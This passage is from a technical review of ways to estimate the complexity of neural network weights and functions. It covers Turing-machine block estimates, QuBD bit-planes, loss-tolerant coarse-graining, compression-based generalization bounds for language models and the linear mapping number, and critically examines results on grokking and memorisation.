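The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) does the counting with Turing machines, simple computers that read and write one cell of a tape at a time. A machine with n states and two symbols needs an instruction for each of the 2n combinations of state and symbol. An instruction either writes a 0 or 1, moves left or right and enters one of the n states (4n options), or writes a 0 or 1 and halts (2 options). This gives (4n + 2)^(2n) machines, which is 10,000 for two states, 11 billion for four and 27 trillion for five. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues note that the five-state survey took 450 days of processor time. Six states would give more than 3,000 times as many machines as five.

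Researchers run the machines up to a step limit, discard those that haven't halted, and record what the others print. Then

CTM(s) = −log₂ (share of halting machines that print s)

If one in 1,024 halting machines prints a pattern, the pattern's estimated complexity is 10 bits, rising to about 20 bits if only one in a million prints it. For weight matrices, researchers use a two-dimensional version of the table, which covers binary squares of up to 4 by 4 cells.

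The table is more reliable for ranking patterns than for estimating their complexity in bits. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 binary 4-by-4 squares, and their shares can't add up to more than 1, so the average value in the table must be at least 16 bits. Writing out the 16 cells takes 16 bits plus a fixed overhead. For objects this small, the unknown constant in the coding theorem can be as large as the differences a researcher wants to measure.

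### Adding up the blocks

Zenil and colleagues extended the table to larger objects in 2018 with the Block Decomposition Method (BDM). It cuts a matrix W into blocks that don't overlap and charges the full table value only once for each distinct block b, plus the logarithm of the number of times n_b that the block occurs:

BDM(W) = Σ [CTM(b) + log₂ n_b], over the distinct blocks b

An 8-by-8 binary matrix has four such blocks. Suppose the table gives 22 bits to the all-zero block and 31 bits to each irregular one.

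| The four blocks | Formula | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four all-zero blocks | CTM(zero) + log₂ 4 | 24 |
| Four copies of an irregular block A | CTM(A) + log₂ 4 | 33 |
| Three copies of A and one of B | CTM(A) + log₂ 3 + CTM(B) | 63.6 |
| Four different irregular blocks | CTM(A) + CTM(B) + CTM(C) + CTM(D) | 124 |

The all-zero matrix has an estimated complexity 0.19 times that of the most irregular one. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report the same ratio for an all-zero 8-by-8 matrix and a random one.

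BDM overestimates Kolmogorov complexity when a pattern extends beyond single blocks. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, but a matrix filled with them consists of blocks that look random. BDM underestimates complexity when the same few blocks recur in an irregular order, because the formula counts repeats without recording their positions. If a matrix has 1,000 blocks, half of them A and half B, the repeats add only 2 × log₂ 500 ≈ 18 bits, while specifying a random arrangement of those blocks takes about 995 bits. BDM is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, unlike the length of a compressed file.

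The estimate also depends on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Suppose each column of an 8-by-8 matrix holds the weights of one neuron, with four columns of ones followed by four columns of zeros. Two of its 4-by-4 blocks are all ones and two are all zeros, so the estimate is CTM(ones) + CTM(zeros) + 2. If we reorder the neurons so that the columns alternate, and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function. But the matrix now consists of four identical striped blocks, and the estimate is CTM(stripes) + 2.

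### Saturation

In a large matrix, the table eventually runs out of new blocks. If m blocks are random, the expected share of the 65,536 possible ones that appear at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^m ≈ 1 − e^(−m/65,536)

| Random blocks | Binary weights | Share of possible blocks seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 21,600 | 2% |
| 65,536 | 1.05 million | 63% |
| 151,000 | 2.4 million | 90% |
| 196,000 | 3.1 million | 95% |
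| 524,000 | 8.4 million | 99.97% |

Once nearly every possible block has appeared, the table values add up to almost the same total whatever the matrix looks like, and the estimate grows only through the logarithms of the block counts. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call this saturation. Doubling a random matrix from one billion to two billion binary weights adds a billion bits to its true complexity but only 65,536 bits to BDM. At that size, BDM measures little more than how evenly the blocks are distributed, which block entropy measures without a table computed from Turing machines.

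### Binarised networks

BDM needs binary matrices, but ordinary weights are real numbers. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) therefore trained binarised networks, which use only the sign of each weight to compute their output. Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor doesn't change any signs, so this version of BDM is unaffected by one of the reparameterisations that change effective rank and α.

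To avoid saturation, they kept the networks small and shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels. For each design they trained 200 networks, each on a different selection of 25,000 images, and stopped when the validation loss no longer improved. They then correlated the training loss, epoch by epoch, with BDM and with the entropy of the same 4-by-4 blocks. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlations.

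| Data | Hidden layers | Weights | BDM and loss | Entropy and loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8, 4 | 872 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.47–0.60 | 52% |
| MNIST | 16, 8 | 1,808 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.55–0.65 | 68% |
| MNIST | 32, 16 | 3,872 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.74–0.79 | 80% |
| MNIST | 128, 64 | 21,632 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.86–0.87 | 89% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 32, 16 | 3,872 | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.17 | 73% |
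| Synthetic waves | 64, 32 | 5,440 | 0.71–0.77 | 0.36–0.45 | 97% |
| Phone sensors, prepared features | 8, 4 | 4,544 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.68–0.77 | 74% |
| Phone sensors, raw signals | 4, 16 | 4,768 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.57–0.70 | 51% |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | 32, 16 | 3,872 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.60–0.66 | – |
| Random images and labels | 32, 16 | 3,872 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.75–0.80 | – |

BDM followed the loss more closely than entropy did on the two image sets and the synthetic waves, but not on the phone-sensor data, where the task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. The 2025 preprint of the same paper, which covered only MNIST and random data, described BDM's advantage as consistent. The journal version added the other data sets and, because of the phone-sensor result, claims only that BDM generally does better.

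These correlations don't measure how much the networks compressed. Sakabe and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before correlating them, so a 1% fall in BDM looks the same as a 90% fall.

The gap between BDM and entropy shrinks in larger networks because entropy's correlation rises, while BDM's hardly changes beyond the second-smallest network. The paper instead attributes the shrinking gap to BDM becoming more like entropy, but even the largest MNIST network has only about 1,350 blocks, far too few to saturate the table. Entropy probably does worse in the smallest network because there are only about 54 blocks. If they are all different, their entropy is at its maximum of 5.8 bits, and it doesn't change until some blocks start to repeat. Part of BDM's advantage may therefore come from entropy being a poor measure for so few blocks.

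BDM also fell with the loss in the random-label control, the more direct test of memorisation, with a correlation of about 0.68. Falling BDM therefore does not by itself show that a network has found a rule. Sakabe and colleagues rely instead on the gap between BDM's correlation with the loss and entropy's, which nearly disappeared in both controls. They conclude that BDM responds to structure in the task and that entropy mainly reflects memorisation.

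However, these control networks can't have memorised much. The 25,000 shuffled labels contain about 83,000 bits, and 3,872 binary weights can store at most 3,872 bits, under 5% of that. The settings of the normalisation layers could hold some more, but nowhere near enough to make up the difference. Rescaling the loss hides how little of the data the networks fitted. A network large enough to memorise all its shuffled labels would be a better control, although it would bring BDM closer to saturation.

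### Quartiles in the 48-layer transformer

Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied BDM to the 48-layer transformer on which they measured causal scores. They sorted each layer's weights into quartiles, replaced every weight with its quartile number (0 to 3), cut the result into 4-by-4 blocks and added up the estimates for all layers. Using quartiles is a sensible precaution against mistaking weight decay for compression, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the estimate.

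The estimate stayed high between steps 100 and 1,000, while the network was memorising. It dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as test accuracy rose, and was lowest at step 100,000. The paper plots this curve but gives no values in its main text. Over the same period, pictures of the weights changed from something like static to horizontal and vertical bands.

The main text doesn't explain how the researchers looked up blocks with four symbols. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, such blocks, and the table that the text describes is binary. The missing step affects how to read the curve, because each layer has about 3.1 million weights:

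| Possible treatment of the four symbols | Blocks per table and layer | Share of possible blocks seen in random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Split each number into two bits, one matrix for each | 197,000 | 95% |
| Write the two bits side by side in one matrix | 393,000 | 99.8% |
| Use a four-symbol table | 197,000 | under 0.01% |

With either binary treatment, the estimate starts out saturated. It can still drop if many kinds of block disappear, as they would when bands replace static, so saturation doesn't account for the drop. But saturation compresses the scale, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of the number of bits saved. A four-symbol table would avoid saturation, but the standard two-dimensional tables don't cover four symbols.

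Using quartiles also corrects only for uniform shrinking. If weight decay shrinks the weights of unused neurons more than the rest, entire rows or columns fall into the two middle quartiles and form bands, even if the network hasn't found a rule. The drop in estimated complexity is therefore good evidence that the weights became more orderly, but weaker evidence that the order comes from modular arithmetic.

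### Splitting weights into bit-planes

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues developed the Quantized Block Decomposition method (QuBD) to apply the binary table to ordinary networks. For each weight matrix, it has four steps:

1. Move the most extreme 0.1% of the weights to the edge of the remaining range, and divide that range into 255 equal steps, so that every weight becomes a whole number from 0 to 255.
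2. Write each number with eight binary digits.
3. Collect the first digits of all the weights in one binary matrix, the second digits in another, and so on. These matrices are called bit-planes.
4. Calculate BDM for each bit-plane and add up the eight results.

With four digits instead of eight, the weights 4 and 13 become 0100 and 1101, and the four bit-planes are (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The researchers usually divide the complexity estimate by that of random weights of the same size, so 100% means the weights look as complex as random ones.

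The simplest alternative is to write all eight digits of each weight in a row and use a single table. This produces eight times as many blocks as one bit-plane, so the table reaches 90% saturation at about 300,000 weights instead of 2.4 million. QuBD therefore delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. The largest network in the paper's Fashion-MNIST experiments has a 4,096 by 2,048 weight matrix, and if those weights are random, each possible block occurs about eight times on every bit-plane.

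To test whether the estimate still works at such sizes, the researchers took an orderly arrangement of eight symbols and shuffled a growing share of it. Shuffling keeps the number of each symbol the same, and a standard formula gives the complexity that shuffling adds. For objects of up to 100 million symbols, QuBD kept a larger gap between the orderly and shuffled versions than the alternatives did. In the saturated range, it captured only a small part of the added complexity, but enough to tell the versions apart.

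The paper also proves that keeping more bit-planes brings the ideal complexity of the rounded weights closer to that of the original weights. The proof doesn't cover BDM's errors in estimating the complexity of the rounded weights. QuBD also treats the bit-planes as independent, which the researchers concede can make the estimate too high. For example, two almost equal weights on either side of the middle of the range get the codes 127 and 128, or 01111111 and 10000000. The second digit is therefore always the opposite of the first for weights near the middle, but QuBD adds the complexity of both digits to its estimate.

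### Learning, overfitting and grokking

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained four multilayer perceptrons, with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, on varying numbers of Fashion-MNIST images. Training on more images raised test accuracy and lowered QuBD. Two simpler measures, BDM on the signs of the weights and the gzip-compressed size of the raw weight file, failed to track learning in this way. In an appendix, gzip gave clearer results on the bit-planes. Part of QuBD's success may therefore come from rounding the weights and separating their digits, not from the table of Turing machines.

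The number of images is also confounded with the amount of training. If every network trained for the stated 100 epochs, those with 40,000 images received about 31,000 weight updates and those with 4,000 images only about 3,200. Weight decay then had about ten times as many updates to simplify the weights of the networks with more data. Training all the networks for the same number of updates would separate the two effects.

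Tracking one of these perceptrons through training is more informative about memorisation. QuBD fell while the network was learning and rose again once it began to overfit. Weight decay can't easily explain the rise, because it acts throughout training. The compression hypothesis predicts this pattern. By contrast, effective information stayed flat during overfitting, and α kept falling as test accuracy collapsed. However, the paper has no random-label control, so it is still unclear how QuBD behaves in a network that can only memorise.

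On addition modulo 97, a perceptron with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons fitted the half of the table used for training within a few epochs and generalised after about 1,000. QuBD stayed high while the validation loss was high, fell once that loss had reached zero, and kept falling afterwards. In Zhang, Shen and colleagues' deeper network, by contrast, most of the drop in block complexity happened while test accuracy was rising.

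The method also runs on large models, including the Pythia language models, whose published checkpoints span training on about 300 billion tokens. In the version with a billion weights, QuBD kept falling after the loss had levelled off. In this model and three smaller ones, the estimate for the plane of first digits was nearly flat at first and fell only late in training, while BDM on the signs again did not track the change. The models saw their data only once, so these results provide no evidence about overfitting, and there is only one run of each size.

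### How far the estimate falls

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. According to the text, the largest Fashion-MNIST network fell to about 5% of its initial complexity, but a table for the same networks lists values near 95%. The paper's formula defines the reported value as a ratio, so 5% would mean that a network has lost nearly all its estimated complexity.

| Weights in the network | Listed value for QuBD | Left over, if the value is a reduction |
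|---|---|---|
| 0.57 million | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 1.46 million | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| 4.24 million | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 13.71 million | 96.3% | 3.7% |

The table's values are more likely to be reductions, as the caption labels them, than ratios. As reductions, they roughly agree with the text, which reports the strongest effect in the largest network. If they were ratios, the largest network would have lost under 4% of its complexity and the smallest about 10%.

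That would be a surprisingly large fall. Random weights are about equally complex on every bit-plane, so an overall ratio of 5% means no plane can be above 40%. In the pretrained vision models in the same paper, the lower planes stay close to 100%. Even the last digit would become predictable only if most of the perceptron's weights had the same eight-digit code. Weight decay could do this by shrinking unused weights almost to zero. Until Bakhtiarifard and colleagues clear up the discrepancy, the direction of the change is more reliable than either figure.

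### Pretrained models and the choice of range

The broadest comparison covers 100 pretrained vision models with 1 to 100 million weights. In all of them, the plane of first digits was simpler than in an untrained copy, while the lowest planes showed no reduction. The ratio hardly depended on the size of the model. But it depended heavily on how many extreme weights the researchers cut off before rounding:

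| Treatment of extreme weights | Median ratio for the first digits |
|---|---|
| Cut off 0.1% | 89% |
| Cut off 0.01% | 78% |
| Keep all | 35% |

Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, except for a single weight of 1. The range from −0.1 to 1 has a midpoint of 0.45, so every weight but one has a first digit of 0. The bit-plane is almost blank, but it becomes irregular again if we remove the large weight. A low ratio may therefore mean that training produced a few very large weights, with no pattern among the rest. The Fashion-MNIST trend persisted when the researchers changed the rounding method, but ratios from papers with different cut-offs aren't comparable.

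The arrangement of the weights also matters, at least in convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image. Separating weights from the same grid raised the ratio for ResNet-18 by up to 12.5 percentage points, while other arrangements that kept each grid together changed it by at most 1.6 points. Much of the order that QuBD finds in this network therefore lies within the grids, where neighbouring weights belong together. Neurons in a fully connected layer have no natural order, so shuffling them would show how much the network's estimate depends on their arbitrary order.

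### Complexity that the network does not need

For five of the vision models, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues compared QuBD with the effect of storing the weights less precisely. Of the 16 bit-planes they used, only the top five showed a clear reduction in complexity, and the lower planes were close to random. ImageNet accuracy held up well when they rounded the weights to somewhere between four and six bits, so the lower bits contributed little to accuracy. They suggest using QuBD to choose how many bits to keep, but have not yet compared it with established methods.

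They describe the lower planes as containing less algorithmic information, but in Kolmogorov's sense a random plane contains the most. A total over all the planes therefore comes mostly from digits that barely affect the network's answers. The total can also fall because noise disappears, even if what the network has learned stays the same. To deal with this, DeMoss and colleagues discard such detail before compressing the weights with bzip2, another file compressor.

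A network's weights can also be simple by design. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard et al., 2026) presents a training method that enforces structure in the weights from the start. The later QuBD paper reports that the method makes networks easier to compress without loss of performance. This helps with storage and shows that good performance is compatible with simpler weights. It is not evidence that ordinary training finds simple solutions by itself, and a low block estimate for such a network would partly reflect the enforced structure.

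## Compressing the weights up to a fixed loss tolerance

DeMoss and colleagues coarse-grain a network's weights, discarding as much detail as they can without changing the loss by more than a set tolerance. This removes digits that hardly affect the network's answers. They then compress the coarse-grained weights into a file and measure its size in bits. By this measure, a network compresses when the file shrinks.

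### Noise in the weights

A network's weights start as random numbers, and training adds more randomness. If a weight lies between 0 and 1 and its value matters only to the nearest 0.01, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits are enough to specify it. The other 25 bits of a 32-bit number are noise, but an ordinary file compressor keeps them because it must restore the file exactly.

When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights with bzip2, the file size hardly changed during training. It dipped slightly for the regularised networks at around 1,000 steps, when those networks generalised. The file sizes are more than ten times larger than the values in the other complexity plots, and their curves would look flat on the scale of those plots.

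No general procedure can remove the noise, because no program can decide for every string whether it is random. Aaronson and colleagues faced this problem in 2014 when they simulated two liquids mixing. They smoothed and rounded the simulation's state before compressing it, and found that complexity rose and then fell as the liquids mixed. But the numbers depended on how much smoothing they chose.

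For a neural network, the loss offers a less arbitrary standard. In their plain-language account, DeMoss and colleagues compare their method to JPEG, which saves space by dropping fine detail that the human eye barely notices. They drop detail in the weights that the loss barely registers. If θ is the full list of weights, L the loss on the training data and ε the tolerance, then

complexity(θ) = min { K(θ̂) : |L(θ̂) − L(θ)| < ε }

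where θ̂ is any coarser list of weights. In practice, the size of a compressed file stands in for the Kolmogorov complexity K.

### The search for the smallest file

The algorithm looks for the coarsest acceptable weights by trial and error:

1. Choose a rank threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a bin size Δ.
2. Truncate each weight matrix by keeping its largest singular values until their shares of the total add up to at least τ.
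3. Round all the remaining numbers to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Calculate the loss with the coarse weights. If it differs from the original loss by ε or more, reject this attempt.
5. Otherwise, compress the coarse weights with bzip2 and record the file size.
6. Choose a new τ and Δ and repeat. The smallest file is the estimate.

The new values come from Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next.

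For a matrix with singular values 17, 1, 1 and 1, a threshold of 0.8 keeps one direction and a threshold of 0.9 keeps two. Truncation saves space only if few directions remain. A 128-by-128 matrix has 16,384 entries. Ten directions take about 2,560 numbers, but 64 directions save nothing. In that case the algorithm rounds the original matrix instead. With a bin size of 0.1, the weights 0.234 and −0.04 become 0.2 and 0. Coarse bins produce many identical values, which bzip2 can store in less space.

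The measure can distinguish a memorising network from a generalising one only because rounding and truncation keep the search close to the network's original weights. Taken literally, the definition allows any weights with nearly the same training loss, however different they are from the originals. In modular addition, the rule fits the training pairs as well as a memorised table does. If the two networks had equal training loss, they would therefore get the same value, namely the size of the simplest network that fits the data that well.

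The tolerance ε is also a choice, and DeMoss and colleagues set it to 1 for their main results. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a network that was nearly certain of every training answer may, after compression, give the correct one a probability of only about 37% on (geometric) average. Correcting the compressed network's answers then takes up to 1.44 bits each, or about 3,700 bits for 2,554 training pairs. A principled way to set ε is to minimise the total description length, which is the file size plus the bits needed for corrections. When DeMoss and colleagues varied ε for their final networks, they described the file size with curves of the form a log ε + b, in which each tenfold increase in ε reduces the file size by the same number of bits.

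Setting the tolerance on loss rather than accuracy keeps the link to description length. Loss is also the stricter test, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that a count of directions judged by accuracy can indicate compression that the network's outputs do not show.

### Rise and fall on modular arithmetic

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, multiplication, subtraction and division modulo 113. The networks for addition and multiplication had one layer and trained on 20% of the pairs, while those for subtraction and division had two layers and trained on 30%. One set of networks had no regularisation, another had weight decay alone, and a third combined weight decay with noise in the weights and a penalty on spectral entropy. Most of the curves average six random seeds.

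In the networks with the full combination, complexity rose while they memorised the training pairs and fell as they generalised. In the networks without regularisation, complexity rose and stayed high, and they never generalised. The coarse-grained files were 30 to 40 times smaller than the raw weights compressed with bzip2. *Complexity dynamics of learning systems* (DeMoss, 2025), a doctoral thesis that builds on the same measure, describes the change as a phase transition in complexity.

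Effective rank fell when the regularised networks generalised and stayed close to its maximum throughout training in the unregularised ones, but it did not show the rise during memorisation.

A weaker compressor that only rounds the weights, without truncating the matrices, gave estimates about twice as large. These estimates still rose and fell under the full combination of regularisers, but for networks trained with weight decay alone, the rise and fall disappeared on addition and subtraction. A flat complexity curve can therefore mean that the compressor is too weak to detect a change.

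### Why an untrained network counts as simple

Complexity starts low and can therefore rise during memorisation, even though random weights are about as irregular as a list of numbers can be. An untrained network's loss is usually close to 4.73 nats, the loss from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Rounding all its weights to zero makes it give every answer the same probability, which brings its loss to 4.73 nats. This change is well within a tolerance of 1 nat, so the search can accept the all-zero network, which compresses to almost nothing. Once training has brought the loss below 3.73 nats, the all-zero network is no longer acceptable, and the compressed file has to contain some of what the network has learned.

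Block-based estimates assign maximal complexity to the same untrained network. QuBD, the estimate from Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, starts at about 100% and so cannot rise. Block complexity also did not increase during memorisation in the 48-layer transformer of Zhang, Shen and colleagues.

| Measure | Untrained | After memorising | After generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size after coarse-graining | low | high | lower |
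| Effective rank of the weights | near maximum | near maximum | lower |
| Block complexity, 48-layer transformer | high | high | low |
| QuBD, perceptron on arithmetic modulo 97 | about 100% | high | lower |

The two kinds of estimate are compatible because they describe different objects. Block-based methods estimate how many bits it takes to describe the network's particular weights at the precision the researcher has chosen. Coarse-graining estimates how many bits it takes to describe a rougher version that performs about as well, and when the network is only guessing, almost any weights match its performance. Of the measures in the table, only coarse-graining can show the information in the network increasing as it memorises. A block-based estimate can rise later in training if it has fallen first, as QuBD did when a perceptron began to overfit its clothing images.

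### One bin size for all the weights

The height of the peak is a poor measure of how much the network has memorised, because the algorithm rounds all the weights with the same bin size. If a few weights need fine bins, the rounding also preserves the noise in all the others.

Suppose a network needs bins 0.1 wide and has 100,000 unused weights spread evenly between −0.35 and 0.35. Each unused weight rounds to one of seven values, which takes 2.8 bits, so they add about 280,000 bits of noise to the file. At the learning rate and decay strength in these experiments, weight decay shrinks unused weights to a tenth of their size in about 2,300 steps. They then all round to zero and take up almost no space, so the estimate falls by about 280,000 bits even if the network has learned nothing in the meantime. Truncation doesn't prevent this if the noise is spread evenly over many directions. DeMoss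 and colleagues acknowledge that separate bin sizes for different groups of weights would compress better, but say they used a single size for simplicity.

Reparameterisation causes a similar problem. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function, but the outgoing weights need bins a hundred times finer.

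The experiments can't show how much of the measured fall in complexity comes from weight decay, because the networks that generalised were trained with it and the unregularised networks were not. The paper has no control network trained on random labels with the full regularisation. If complexity stayed high in such a network, the fall in the other networks would be much stronger evidence that learning a rule simplifies the weights.

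### Penalising spectral entropy during training

DeMoss and colleagues also tried to make networks simpler directly. They added random noise to every weight on each pass through the network, as Hinton and van Camp had done, because even small weights can store fine detail. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for addition and multiplication and 0.001 for the other two operations.

The second addition was a penalty of 0.1 times the spectral entropy of the weights. A random 128-by-128 matrix has an effective rank of about 103 and an entropy of 4.63, so it adds 0.46 to the loss. Reducing its effective rank to 10 halves that to 0.23. The penalty strongly influences training once the network has fitted its training pairs and little other loss remains. Unlike weight decay, the penalty doesn't change if the whole matrix shrinks, so training can lower it only by concentrating the matrix's strength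 in fewer directions.

Networks trained with noise, the entropy penalty and weight decay generalised on all four operations. Of all the networks tested, they had the lowest effective rank, the smallest compressed files, and the lowest total of file size and remaining error in bits. Most of this is expected because the estimate relies on rounding and truncation, and noise makes weights easier to round while the penalty makes matrices easier to truncate. The result shows that a highly compressible network can generalise. It does not show that the penalty caused the generalisation, because weight decay alone also led to grokking on these tasks. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* reports that imposing low rank on a network does not speed up grokking, so a low-rank solution may be easier to store without being easier to find during training.

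### From file size to a bound on test error

A compressed file can also provide a guarantee about unseen examples. For a single model chosen in advance and tested on n independent examples, the probability that its true error exceeds its measured error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The model that training produces depends on the data, so the guarantee has to cover every model it might have produced. We can allow a total failure probability of δ and give each model with a K-bit description a share of δ × 2^(−K). If no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a model's share and solving for t gives the margin to add to that model's measured error.

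Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this argument with a file of C bits in place of K. With natural logarithms, and an extra term for marking where the file ends, the bound for error rates is

test error ≤ training error + √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

DeMoss and colleagues print the same formula without the factor ln 2, which makes the square root about 20% larger if the complexity is in bits. For their 2,554 training pairs, and ignoring the two small terms, the square root works out as follows:

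| Description | Bits | Allowance for test error |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, as a line of code | 160 | 0.15 |
| Needed for an allowance of 0.5 | 1,840 | 0.50 |
| Needed to beat guessing | 7,240 | 0.99 |
| Lookup table of the training answers | 17,400 | 1.54 |
| Raw weights of a one-layer transformer | 7.2 million | 31 |

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees no better error than guessing, which is 99.1% here. The lookup table gets a vacuous bound, as it should. For the bound to guarantee an error below 50%, even a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 1,840 bits, or 230 bytes.

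None of the networks in the experiments compressed well enough for a useful guarantee. Raw weights hardly compress, so dividing their 7.2 million bits by 30 to 40 gives a rough estimate of 180,000 to 240,000 bits for a compressed one-layer network, and an allowance of about 5 or 6. By this estimate, the compressed network is larger than the complete table of 12,769 answers, which takes about 87,000 bits. The regularised networks had the shortest total description in the comparison, but sending the table would still have taken fewer bits.

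DeMoss and colleagues attribute the vacuous bounds to large networks and a small data set, and say they did not aim for the tightest possible bounds. The networks did generalise, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The bounds are for the coarse-grained networks, which may make more errors than the originals.

### Bounds for large language models

Language models have far more weights than these transformers, but their training sets are larger by an even greater factor. A generalization guarantee depends on the number of bits in the model per training example, so it can be easier to prove one for a larger model.

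Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 849 million weights. The bound requires a loss with an upper limit, but their loss, measured in bits per token, has none. They therefore mixed a small share α of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, so that every token had a probability of at least α/V, where V is the vocabulary size.

Unlike DeMoss and colleagues, they froze the random starting weights and trained a much shorter list of numbers that determined low-rank changes to some of the matrices. A random seed is enough to recreate the starting weights, so the file only has to contain the seed and the list. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights.

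| | Compressed model | Ordinary model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured on held-out text, bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | – |
| Bound on errors in predicting the next token | 96.4% | 100% | 99.99% |

The compressed model has a meaningful guarantee but often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model predicts much better, but its bound is vacuous. Shuffling the order of the tokens in each training sequence made the compressed model's bounds worse, and the bound for predicting the exact next token became vacuous, which suggests that the guarantee depends on structure in the data.

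Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more compressible and get better bounds, but their figures support this only weakly. The bounds for the four larger models range from 11.95 to 12.10 bits per token, a small improvement on 12.12, and two of the four have slightly worse bounds for exact predictions. However, they tried fewer settings for the larger models, so better bounds may be possible.

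These bounds count each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token instead. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the proof compares the loss on each token with the loss expected from the preceding text. There are so many more tokens than documents that the models need much less compression. LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights, gets a non-vacuous bound after its trained weights are rounded to a few bits each. At 2 bits per weight, it has 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the data set. By the rough estimate above, the modular-addition networks have 70 to 90 bits per training pair.

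The token-level guarantee is narrower, however, and covers new continuations of contexts in the training data but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative because most contexts can continue in many ways. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound correlated almost perfectly with performance on other tasks.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studies models whose training data grow in proportion to their number of weights, at about 20 tokens per weight. As these models grow, their loss varies less from token to token, and they appear to store less information per weight. The paper combines these two trends into a bound on the gap between training and test loss that shrinks as models grow.

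*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives non-vacuous bounds for choosing a prompt instead of bounds based on the weights, which it notes are often still vacuous for large language models. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) continues the theoretical work, but there is no known numerical bound for a leading model of 2026.

In their token-level work, Lotfi and colleagues also found that as they compressed a model more heavily, its ability to recall memorised facts from the training data deteriorated faster than its ability to recognise structured patterns. One would expect this if facts have to be stored one by one while a pattern has a short description.

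## Measuring the complexity of the function instead of the stored weights

Spectral, block-based and coarse-graining measures are all computed from the stored weights, but many different sets of weights produce the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by w₁ and then by w₂. The pairs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (60, 0.1) all multiply the input by 6, but the sums of their squares are 13, 37 and about 3,600. Similarly, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. So does reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, if their weights move with them. A layer of 512 different neurons has 512! possible orders, so a weight file contains log₂ 512! ≈ 3,875 bits that specify the order and have no effect on the outputs.

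A measure of the function leaves out stored bits that don't affect the network's outputs. Weight decay can't lower it just by shrinking weights whose size doesn't affect those outputs, and researchers can use it to compare networks with different designs. But most tasks have too many possible inputs to list every output, so researchers have to examine the function indirectly. The linear mapping number uses outputs at points between known inputs, the local learning coefficient uses the loss around the trained weights, and the prequential code uses predictions made during training.

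### Linear mapping number

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear rule within each. The number of regions is a natural measure of complexity, but it exists only for networks made of linear pieces. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, extended the idea to smooth networks with the linear mapping number (LMN), which takes four steps:

1. Take two inputs and 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
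2. Calculate the network's outputs at these points. For each output number, find r², its squared correlation with the position along the line. The average r² is the connectivity of the two inputs.
3. Enter the connectivity of every pair of inputs in a square table, with ones on the diagonal.
4. Calculate the effective rank of the table, which is the LMN.

If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with perfect connectivity inside each group and none between groups, the LMN is 3. For just two inputs it lies between 1 and 2:

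| Output along the line between two inputs | Connectivity | LMN |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 1 |
| Flat, then rising from the midpoint (one ReLU neuron) | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| Symmetric parabola | 0 | 2 |

The middle row shows that the LMN is a soft count. The two inputs lie in different linear regions, but the LMN is well below 2 because one bend leaves the output fairly close to a straight line.

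In a network with no nonlinear neurons, the LMN is always 1, however large the weights are. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the LMN to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. They also argue that the LMN can be interpreted directly as information, because a set of linear rules that replaced the network would be about LMN times the size of one rule.

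### Addition, permutations and XOR

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer perceptrons on addition modulo 31, on composing permutations of four objects, and on 5-digit XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. They trained each network on 80% of all possible pairs for 20,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.2.

On all three tasks, the LMN fell steadily between the step when training accuracy reached 100% and the step when test accuracy did. During this period it was roughly linear in the test loss, while the relation between the weight norm and the test loss was more complicated. On addition and permutations, the LMN levelled off once the network had generalised.

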